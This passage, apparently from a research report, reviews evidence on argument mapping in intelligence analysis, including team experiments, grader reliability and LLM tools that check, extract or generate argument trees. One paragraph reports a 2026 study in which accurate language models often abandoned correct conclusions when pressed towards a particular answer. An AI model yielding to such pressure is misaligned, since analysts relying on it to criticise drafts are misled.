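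A more serious complication is that the BARD teams were compared with individuals. About five members of each team were active in an average week. If five people write separate reports and the marks follow a bell curve, the best report will on average be about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean. A team that always recognised its best report would therefore beat the average individual by almost as much as the BARD teams did on Cyberattack, without a network or any other technique. Real teams don't always recognise their best report, but much of the gain could still have come from comparing groups with individuals.

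The researchers admit that they never compared BARD teams with teams using ordinary software, but they think it highly unlikely that such teams could have done as well on these problems. An earlier experiment gives them some support. Individuals using BARD without its social features earned 48% of the points, while individuals using a word processor earned 32%, a Glass' delta of 0.8. So the network software seems to help people working alone, with an effect about half the average in the team trial. The other half isn't a clean estimate of the value of teamwork, because the two experiments differed in several other ways, including where the participants came from and how the researchers paid them.

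The researchers also chose problems that were ideal for Bayesian networks, and each problem supplied the exact probabilities that a network needs. An analyst working on Hakka has no such figures. The trial is good evidence that software can combine probabilities better than most people can, which matters to anyone whose tree includes probabilities. But a network isn't an argument map, and the trial gives no reason to think that drawing the tree without the calculation would have helped.

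### Checking a tree one step at a time

Analysts also draw maps so that others can check them. In 2020 the research organisation Ought tested whether people could judge a tree if each of them saw only one step of it.

The trees concerned film reviews by Roger Ebert. For each review, an expert who had read all of it wrote a claim that they were at least 90% sure was true or at least 90% sure was false. The expert then built the best tree for the claim, with subclaims under it and short quotations from the review under each subclaim. A second expert added quotations that counted against each step. Participants who hadn't read the review judged single steps. Some estimated how likely a subclaim was to be true, given the quotations for and against it. Others estimated how likely the main claim was to be true, assuming that all the subclaims were.

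The researchers analysed 49 reviews and 2,722 judgments. At least four people judged each step, and the researchers combined their answers into one figure. They accepted a claim only if every step in its tree passed a chosen threshold, which applies the minimum rule to a whole tree.

People who saw only the main claim could do no better than guess. With the trees, the results were:

| What the judges could draw on | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
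|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| Quotations directly under the claim | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| Subclaims with quotations under them | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

Step-by-step checking rejected nearly all the false claims, but also more than half of the true ones. Even this result overstates how well the method works, because the researchers chose the best threshold for each row of results after seeing the answers. For the deepest trees, the best setting accepted a claim if nearly all the estimates for every step were above 23%. Under a more natural rule, which required three-quarters of the estimates for every step to be above 50%, the method accepted 9 false claims and rejected 12 true ones. Judges often disagreed widely about the same step, and on average they rated most false claims as more likely true than false.

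The judges' mistakes are more useful to a mapper than the totals. In eight of the nine trees that wrongly passed, the judges had not noticed that a crucial piece of evidence was missing. One claim was that a reviewer was glad that a film's *political statement* had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the reviewer discussed the film's politics and was excited that the film was spreading, but he was excited about its artistic treatment of history. Every important word in the claim has a counterpart in the subclaims, so the Rabbit Rule would not have caught the gap either.

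The second expert saw the gap but could not point it out, because he could only add quotations and no sentence in the review states what the argument lacks. In an ordinary argument map he could have written an inference objection in his own words, which the researchers recommend allowing.

In other trees, the judges needed context that no single box contained. One false claim, that a film featured high-school activists, was supported by quotations from a review that called the characters "rich kids" and "brats". Details scattered through the full review, such as one character's college degree, showed that the reviewer meant immature people in their twenties. A manager who checks one branch of the Hakka tree has the same problem if the report that explains it is in another branch.

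A poor tree built by the expert was a substantial cause in 8 of the 12 rejections of true claims. Other true claims failed because they depended on evidence that is hard to split into short pieces. For example, a film review may make it clear over two paragraphs that the reviewer likes the film, though no short quotation shows it. Some intelligence has the same problem, such as the general tone of a leader's speeches.

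The experiment had no group that judged the same claims from a prose argument, so it doesn't show whether trees make checking easier. It also used only single-page reviews and trees with about four steps. The researchers hope deeper trees will do better because each step will be simpler, but their results couldn't distinguish deeper trees from shallower ones. If one weak step is enough to reject a tree, more steps also give careless judges more chances to reject a sound argument.

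### What the marks measure

Most of the evidence for better analysis consists of graders' marks, so it matters whether two graders would give the same report the same mark. The Director of National Intelligence's office grades a sample of the agencies' reports against the tradecraft standards of Directive 203. Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman tested a slightly simplified version of the office's rating scale in *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*. This version has eight criteria, each marked from "poor" to "excellent".

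They first asked 41 postgraduate students to grade 27 reports written on SWARM, with three students grading each report. The students had half an hour to study the scale. The researchers measured agreement by the *intraclass correlation*, which is near 0 when graders agree no better than chance and 1 when they agree completely. It was 0.29 when all the criteria counted equally and about 0 when some counted more than others. The students' marks also correlated only weakly, 0.29 at best, with those of the SWARM researchers, who knew the problems and their solutions well.

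A second group of 36 students first practised for 45 minutes, grading a sample report in twos and threes and having to agree on the marks. Agreement rose to 0.61 with equal weights and 0.49 with unequal ones, and the correlation with the experts rose to 0.61 and 0.51. The samples were so small that the true level of agreement could be almost anything. The researchers had also chosen the 13 reports that the first group disagreed about most. Some of that disagreement was probably due to chance, so agreement would have risen somewhat even without practice.

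These figures are for the average of three graders. Reliability for a single grader stayed low and hardly improved with practice, so the researchers say nobody should grade a report alone. Even after practice, the students disagreed a good deal about how well a report described its sources and how clear and logical its argument was, both of which a map should improve.

Random disagreement between markers tends to make a real improvement look smaller, because it widens the spread of marks, and an effect size is the difference in average marks divided by that spread. With marks as reliable as the best in this study, a true effect size of 1.0 would look like about 0.8. Systematic errors are more worrying, because they can create an apparent advantage. One of the directive's criteria is the effective use of visual information, so a report may earn marks just for containing a good diagram. A template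 with a heading for assumptions will also help its users score on assumptions. These features may help readers, but they don't make the conclusion any more likely to be true.

Another criterion is "makes accurate judgments and assessments". On the sheet the students used, the possible ratings were "unclear", "conditioned" and "unconditioned", with "unconditioned" scoring highest. A report could therefore get full marks on accuracy for a firm conclusion that was wrong.

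Marcoci and colleagues left open whether reports that meet the standards are right more often. They cite Richard Immerman, who has written about the reform of American analysis, as saying that a few studies seem to show that such reports are, but they didn't have access to the studies.

Marcoci, Webb and colleagues (2023) later tested part of the link in *Validating a forced-choice method for eliciting quality-of-reasoning judgments*. They collected 279 short arguments that teams had written to justify their answers to problems with known solutions. Raters saw a problem with two of the arguments and chose the better justified one. When the two teams' answers differed in accuracy, online workers chose the more accurate team's argument 62% of the time and experts in judging reasoning chose it 74% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

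So better-looking reasoning tends to come with better answers, at least on these problems, which included syllogisms, visual puzzles and an estimate of the number of sweets in a jar. But a logician who reads two arguments about a syllogism can work out the answer herself and prefer the argument that reaches it. Nobody can work out Hakka's intentions that way, so the link between reasoning and answers may be much weaker for questions like that. The experts also preferred the larger team's argument in up to 85% of comparisons, which is another reason to suspect that BARD and SWARM gained a lot from the number of people involved.

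By this standard, the BARD trial came closer to measuring accuracy than the other studies did, because many of its points were for correct probabilities. Van Gelder and colleagues measured the quality of reasoning in SWARM's reports. The Saudi monarchy has survived well beyond the ten years, but the volunteers in the MITRE experiment judged the argument about it, and nobody asked them how likely it was to fall.

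### Time, training and reluctance

Drawing a map also takes time. The MITRE volunteers took about 21 minutes to read an article, 24 to study the tutorial and 44 to fill in the template, so structuring a three-page article took twice as long as reading it. On average they found the template neither easy nor hard to complete. A professional analyst would get faster with practice, but she also has far more than three pages to work through.

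Cheikes and colleagues kept the training short because analysts had told them they would not use a method that didn't fit into their normal work. They concluded that a blank template with so little training was probably inadequate, and that longer training and stricter templates might work better but would be unpopular. IARPA faced the same conflict in CREATE and allowed at most four hours of training. Commercial courses on Bayesian networks take two or three days. The BARD team managed with two hours, but its volunteers were still about twice as likely to drop out during training as the people working alone. The gains from mapping courses, by comparison, come from students who put in somewhat under 100 hours.

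*Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, a 2016 study by Artner, Girven and Bruce for the RAND Corporation, a research institute, reports on interviews with managers and specialists and a discussion with a group of analysts. Nearly everyone interviewed said that many analysts found structured techniques too time-consuming, especially for reports with short deadlines. Advocates replied that using a technique early saves analysts time later, when colleagues and editors review the draft.

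The RAND researchers also read 63 finished reports from 2013 and 2014. The CIA puts particular weight on structured techniques, but 23 of the 29 long CIA assessments they read showed no sign of one. The same was true of 10 of the 14 papers from the National Intelligence Council, which produces joint assessments for all the agencies, and 12 of the 20 papers in a third sample from the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency. Analysts who did use a technique mostly used alternative scenarios, along with some lists of warning signs and a check of key assumptions. The researchers mention no argument map in any of the reports.

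Some analysts may have used a map privately and left it out of the report. The researchers doubted that this was common among the CIA assessments, since nearly all of them had a note describing how the analysts had worked. But a map would be easier to leave out than a set of scenarios, because a report can follow the map's structure without showing the map.

The researchers thought the papers that used a technique covered a wider range of outcomes, separated assumptions from judgments better and had more logical arguments. But the researchers knew which papers had used one when they judged them. The analysts had also chosen for themselves whether to use a technique, so better analysts, or those with more time, may have been more likely to do so. Some of the papers without a technique were excellent. The researchers didn't check which papers turned out to be right, and they found that no agency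 routinely measured whether techniques improved its analysis.

SWARM has been used at least once outside the laboratory. According to IARPA, about 100 researchers from Australia's eight leading universities worked on it for three weeks in 2020 to compare ways of relaxing the country's COVID-19 restrictions. They delivered their report, *Roadmap to Recovery*, to the health minister at the end of April. This shows that a large group can use the platform to produce a report quickly and under pressure. But no second group worked on the same question by ordinary means, so we can't tell whether the platform made the report better.

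The Director's office already grades reports every year, so it could record which analysts had drawn a map and compare their marks, as RAND suggested for structured techniques in general. The comparison would be fairer if managers chose at random which assessments had to have a map, and more useful if someone checked the forecasts a year or two later. Long assessments would be the place to start, because the analysts writing them have the most time to draw a map and the most evidence to keep track of.

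## Maps drafted or checked by software

Software can check a map that an analyst has built, extract a map from existing documents, or generate a whole tree from a question, with a probability on every box. Programs have checked maps for years. Large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, have made extraction and generation much more practical. A program that is good at one of these jobs may be bad at the others.

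### Checking a map that an analyst has built

Cogent includes an "Analytics Assistant" that checks a finished argument for errors and signs of bias. Boicu and colleagues demonstrate it on the case of the missing canister. A user had argued that somebody stole the canister, and every argument and item of evidence under that hypothesis supported it. The program warned of a possible bias towards confirming the theft. It can also warn of satisficing on a single hypothesis, and of "absence of evidence" bias, where the user hasn't considered how complete the evidence is.

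The warning about one-sided evidence would be fair for the small Hakka map, where all the evidence is favourable. But the warning depends on the map's shape, not its content, so adding a single weak objection would presumably remove it. None of these checks would reveal that the map lacks a box for whether the sect wants chemical weapons. Boicu and colleagues don't report whether the warnings changed anybody's conclusions.

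*From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026) describes a version of the same check in a system that looks for the causes of software failures in self-driving heavy vehicles. Several language models investigate each failure by different methods. Each must enter at least one item of evidence against its own explanation or state that it found none, which is stricter than a warning that a user can ignore.

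The system also treats agreement between the models as corroboration, which is sound only if their mistakes are independent. Models that read the same incident file can easily make the same mistake.

### Commenting on a draft report

Few analysts draw maps, so a checker that needs a map will help few of them. In January 2023, IARPA's *Using REASON to Improve Intel Analysis* introduced a programme to build software that comments on ordinary draft reports. According to the announcement, which the security news site HSToday published, many structured techniques are not widely used because they take a lot of analysts' time. REASON's software is meant to require no extra effort from the analyst. It has to find further evidence for and against the draft's judgments, identify strengths and weaknesses in the draft's reasoning, and turn both into comments that the analyst can use or ignore, as with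 a grammar checker.

IARPA cites Curveball as its example of what it hopes to prevent. He was the source who invented nearly all the agencies' information on Iraq's supposed mobile biological weapons facilities. Analysts discounted or ignored contrary evidence, and nobody passed on the evidence of his fabrications to policymakers. Software might have pointed an analyst to that evidence if it was in files the software could search, but it could not have made anyone pass the evidence on.

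IARPA planned to run REASON for nearly four years, with an independent team testing the systems. The programme manager, Steven Rieber, thought it had a very good chance of succeeding, though the agency said it could not guarantee this. IARPA's official programme page, *REASON*, lists no results, so it isn't known whether the comments improve reports.

Experiments outside argument mapping suggest that finding bad reasoning is the difficult part for software. Researchers plant a flaw in a sound text and see whether an automatic reviewer reacts. In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025), the planted flaws had no statistically significant effect on the reviews that any of the tested programs wrote. Earlier work had found that such programs caught about 40% of errors. The paper's explanation is that many of those errors, such as a mistake in a standard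 formula, could be spotted with background knowledge alone.

*DREAM* (2026) tested automatic graders on fluent research reports that contained circular arguments or unsupported claims. An existing grader scored these reports only about 9% lower than the sound versions, and it scored several of them higher. A grader designed to probe the reasoning scored them about 40% lower. So a purpose-built check can catch such flaws much better than a general one. Today's models may do better than those in either study.

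The argument about Iraq's aluminium tubes had both kinds of flaw. A program with the right background knowledge might have objected that Iraq had already used this aluminium in rockets. The argument also relied on the unstated premise that the tubes had no other use. Noticing that takes reasoning, which the 2025 reviewers lacked.

A program may also go along with the draft it is supposed to criticise. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) tested fourteen leading language models on data analysis. The models most likely to reach the correct conclusion under neutral conditions were often the most likely to change it when pressed towards a particular answer. A draft that argues for one answer may exert similar pressure, so an agency should not choose a model to check drafts on the basis of accuracy alone.

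An agency could test a program's comments using the design of *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!* (2026), a paper on reports by computer security analysts. The researchers removed explanations and words such as "because" from the reports, then rated whether each of the program's comments clearly covered, partly covered or missed the defect described in a reference comment.

### Extracting a map from text

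*Argument mining* is the automatic extraction of arguments from text. Hunt Lab's *Argument Mining for Intelligence Analysis* gives the example of an analyst judging whether a hostile group has some capability. She needs to know what others have already argued, but finding those arguments in a large set of documents is slow. The lab's prototype, Navigator, shows which claims the documents contain, who makes them, and which are most contested.

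A typical program works in three steps:

1. Find the passages that are part of an argument and leave out the rest.
2. Classify each passage, for example as a claim or a premise.
3. Take the passages in pairs and decide whether one supports the other, attacks it, or does neither.

Cakar and Kristensson (2026), in *The Argument is the Explanation*, report a score of 94.44 on a standard collection of student essays. The score is a *macro F1*. F1 combines *precision*, the share of the program's answers that are right, with *recall*, the share of the right answers that it finds. Suppose an essay contains 20 argumentative passages, and a program marks 25 passages, of which 18 are correct. Its precision is 18/25, or 72%, its recall is 18/20, or 90%, and

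F1 = 2 × 0.72 × 0.90 / (0.72 + 0.90) = 0.80

which researchers often write as 80. A macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for several categories, so a rare category counts as much as a common one.

The program labelled each *token* (a word or part of a word) as the beginning, inside or end of an argumentative passage, or as outside one. With token-by-token scoring, a program that misses the first two words of a long passage still gets most of the credit. When the whole passage had to match exactly, the score was 86.97.

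Both figures measure only the first step. Cakar and Kristensson skipped the second because the formal logic they use afterwards doesn't distinguish claims from premises. They tested the third step on a different collection of short texts, where their best model scored 0.81. The model received passages that people had already marked, so mistakes from the first step couldn't affect this score.

A link on a finished map is right only if the program has found both passages and the relation between them. If we treat the F1 scores as independent success rates, the probability of that is 0.87 × 0.87 × 0.81, or about 61%. This estimate is crude, because F1 isn't a probability and the figures come from different texts, but it is probably a better guide than 94.44 to how much correcting the analyst would have to do.

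Intelligence reports are also harder for software to map than essays. Students writing to persuade usually state their claim and reasons, while an analyst may refer briefly to evidence in other documents and leave out premises that seem obvious. A program that only finds passages can't find unstated premises, and several that mattered were left out of the argument about the tubes.

Long documents are another problem. A report with 100 passages has 9,900 ordered pairs to compare, so Cakar and Kristensson let the user restrict the comparison to nearby sections, because they think the last argument in a document is unlikely to be related to the first. The two might be related in an intelligence report, if the main judgment comes at the start and a caveat about its source comes near the end.

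*GroundWork* (Vink, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that uses language models to sort passages into Toulmin's components. It can also propose a warrant that no document states, which it labels as inferred. When the analyst enters two or more rival claims, the program fills in a matrix like the one used in ACH, rating whether each item of evidence supports or attacks each claim. The analyst can override any rating, and a component the model proposes enters her map only if she accepts it.

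In one of the researchers' own demonstrations, an analyst uses five public reports to assess whether the United States can close its shortage of rare-earth magnets within five years. Most of the evidence in the matrix fits both answers. The reports show that the country is vulnerable but not how quickly it could build new capacity, so she lists the milestones to watch instead of choosing an answer.

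Another demonstration shows how counting the items for and against a claim can mislead. A researcher tests the claim that adding a redesigned cancer drug to an existing treatment helps patients. The program finds 16 items for the claim and 4 against. But 12 of the 16 come from studies of mice, and in the clinical trial 27.7% of patients responded to the combination, compared with 36.0% on the existing treatment alone. The case for the drug depends on the unstated premise that results in mice carry over to people. The researcher discovers this by colouring the items by source, a step that a hurried analyst might skip.

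### Generating a tree and its probabilities

Some programs also write the arguments. *MArgE* (2025) describes a design where a language model writes arguments for and against a claim and gives each one a strength. The program uses a formula to combine the strengths up the tree, and accepts the claim if its final strength is at least 0.5. *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (2026) adds a verdict of "uncertain" for strengths in the middle. *ART* (2026) has the model compare opposing arguments in pairs to make the strengths more consistent.

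In these designs a formula computes the conclusion, so it always follows from the tree. It can still be wrong, because the language model supplied both the arguments and their strengths. *ABDA-NL* (2026) gives the language model a smaller role. The model translates the user's plain English into formal statements and explains the result, while a logic program works out what follows from the rules and assumptions.

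Aperstein, Remez and Apartsin, in *Evidence Matrix Reasoning*, apply a similar idea to ACH. A language model lists signs that would distinguish the hypotheses, then rates how strongly each sign points to each hypothesis and how clearly it appears in each of ten news articles. A fixed formula combines these ratings and picks the hypothesis with the highest total. A sign that points equally to every hypothesis gets a weight of zero, which automates Heuer's advice to remove such evidence. But the formula counts each article separately, so ten articles based on one agency's story would count ten times. The full results are still to come.

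The most informative test so far is by Cheng, Richardson and Chin (2026), in *Analytica*. Their program breaks a claim into a tree of simpler claims, with at most ten at the bottom in the main experiment. Separate language-model agents then research each bottom claim and give it a probability. The researchers compared three ways of carrying these figures up:

- **Direct verdict:** the model reads the reports and probabilities for the boxes below and gives its own figure.
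- **Logic:** the model writes a formula that joins the boxes below with "and", "or" and "not", and the program applies the rules of probability for independent claims.
- **Weighted sum:** the model chooses a weight for each box below and a constant, and the program adds them up.

The test used 736 questions from financial and prediction markets, such as whether to bet on or against a share over the next year. An answer counted as correct if the agent gave its highest probability to the option that turned out best. All the agents ran on o3, an OpenAI model from April 2025. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. Random guessing would score 48%.

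| How the agents researched | No tree | Tree, direct verdict | Tree, logic | Tree, weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web search | 53.9 | 63.2 | 57.6 | 65.6 |
| Writing and running data analyses | 62.0 | 68.9 | 62.8 | 70.1 |
| OpenAI's Deep Research | 63.0 | 69.2 | 66.3 | 71.1 |

The tree with a weighted sum beat the same agent without a tree by about nine percentage points on average. The extra searching that a tree involves probably doesn't explain the whole gain. With ordinary web search, a rival method that combined several lines of reasoning cost twice as much and got only 60.7% right. The differences between the direct verdict and the weighted sum are much less certain, at only one to two and a half points.

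The probabilities were worse than the choices. The *Brier score* is the average squared error of the probabilities (lower is better). On a question with two options, answering 50% every time scores 25 on the scale used here. The weighted sum scored 24.2 with web search and 22.8 with Deep Research. An analyst could learn something from which option the program prefers, but she shouldn't read much into the difference between 70% and 60%.

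Cheng and colleagues also tested whether the conclusion follows from the tree by replacing some of the bottom probabilities with random or reversed ones. The direct verdict hardly changed, because the model relied mainly on the written reports, so the probabilities in the tree had little to do with the figure at the top. The logic formulas were very sensitive to these errors, and the weighted sum was much less so.

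A weighted sum gives steadier results but represents requirements poorly. Suppose the program gives Hakka's expertise, materials and funds a weight of one third each. With the earlier figures of 0.65, 0.75 and 0.65, the sum is 0.68, while multiplying them gives 0.32. If the analyst learns that the sect certainly has no expertise, the sum is still 0.47, though it should be zero. A weighted sum suits indicators better, since a hypothesis can still be true when one is missing. Cheng and colleagues also say that their method works best when the sub-claims are independent, and that ensuring this is still an open problem.

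### Whether the analyst should do the work herself

The argument for automation is that a program can draft the map in a few minutes, leaving the analyst to spend her time judging it. The objection is that she comes to understand the case by drawing the map, so a finished draft would give her the diagram without that understanding.

A consultant, one of the four professionals who tried GroundWork, made the second argument about their own way of working through documents: "It is also my way of learning to understand those documents." Vink and colleagues accept that when a program does the decomposition, it can bypass some of the work through which experts notice context and connections. But their sessions were guided demonstrations of about an hour, none of the four participants was an intelligence analyst, and nobody measured the participants' understanding.

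*The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, warns that AI-generated assessments sound authoritative, so analysts may give them too much weight. Presenting an assessment as a neat tree with a number in every box could increase that risk.

No experiment seems to have compared the conclusions of analysts given a drafted map with those of analysts who drew their own. The closest evidence is indirect. Students at Melbourne who practised mapping for longer improved more, but that result concerns learning a skill rather than getting one case right. In Ought's experiment, people checking trees built by others often failed to notice that a crucial piece of evidence was missing. Students shown a shortened tree of reasons why a car won't start made a similar mistake. An analyst given a map drafted by a person or a program is in the same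 position as these readers.

This evidence is indirect, but it suggests which tasks to give to software. A program can safely do the arithmetic, redraw the boxes and find the passage a quotation comes from, because the analyst can easily check the results. Another of the four professionals wanted AI to do "a lot of remembering, but not a lot of thinking". Choosing the sub-hypotheses and looking for hidden premises are riskier to delegate, because a gap in a draft is hard to see. The analyst could draw the top levels of the tree herself before asking a program for rival hypotheses, missing requirements and contrary evidence, so that she can compare its suggestions with her own view.
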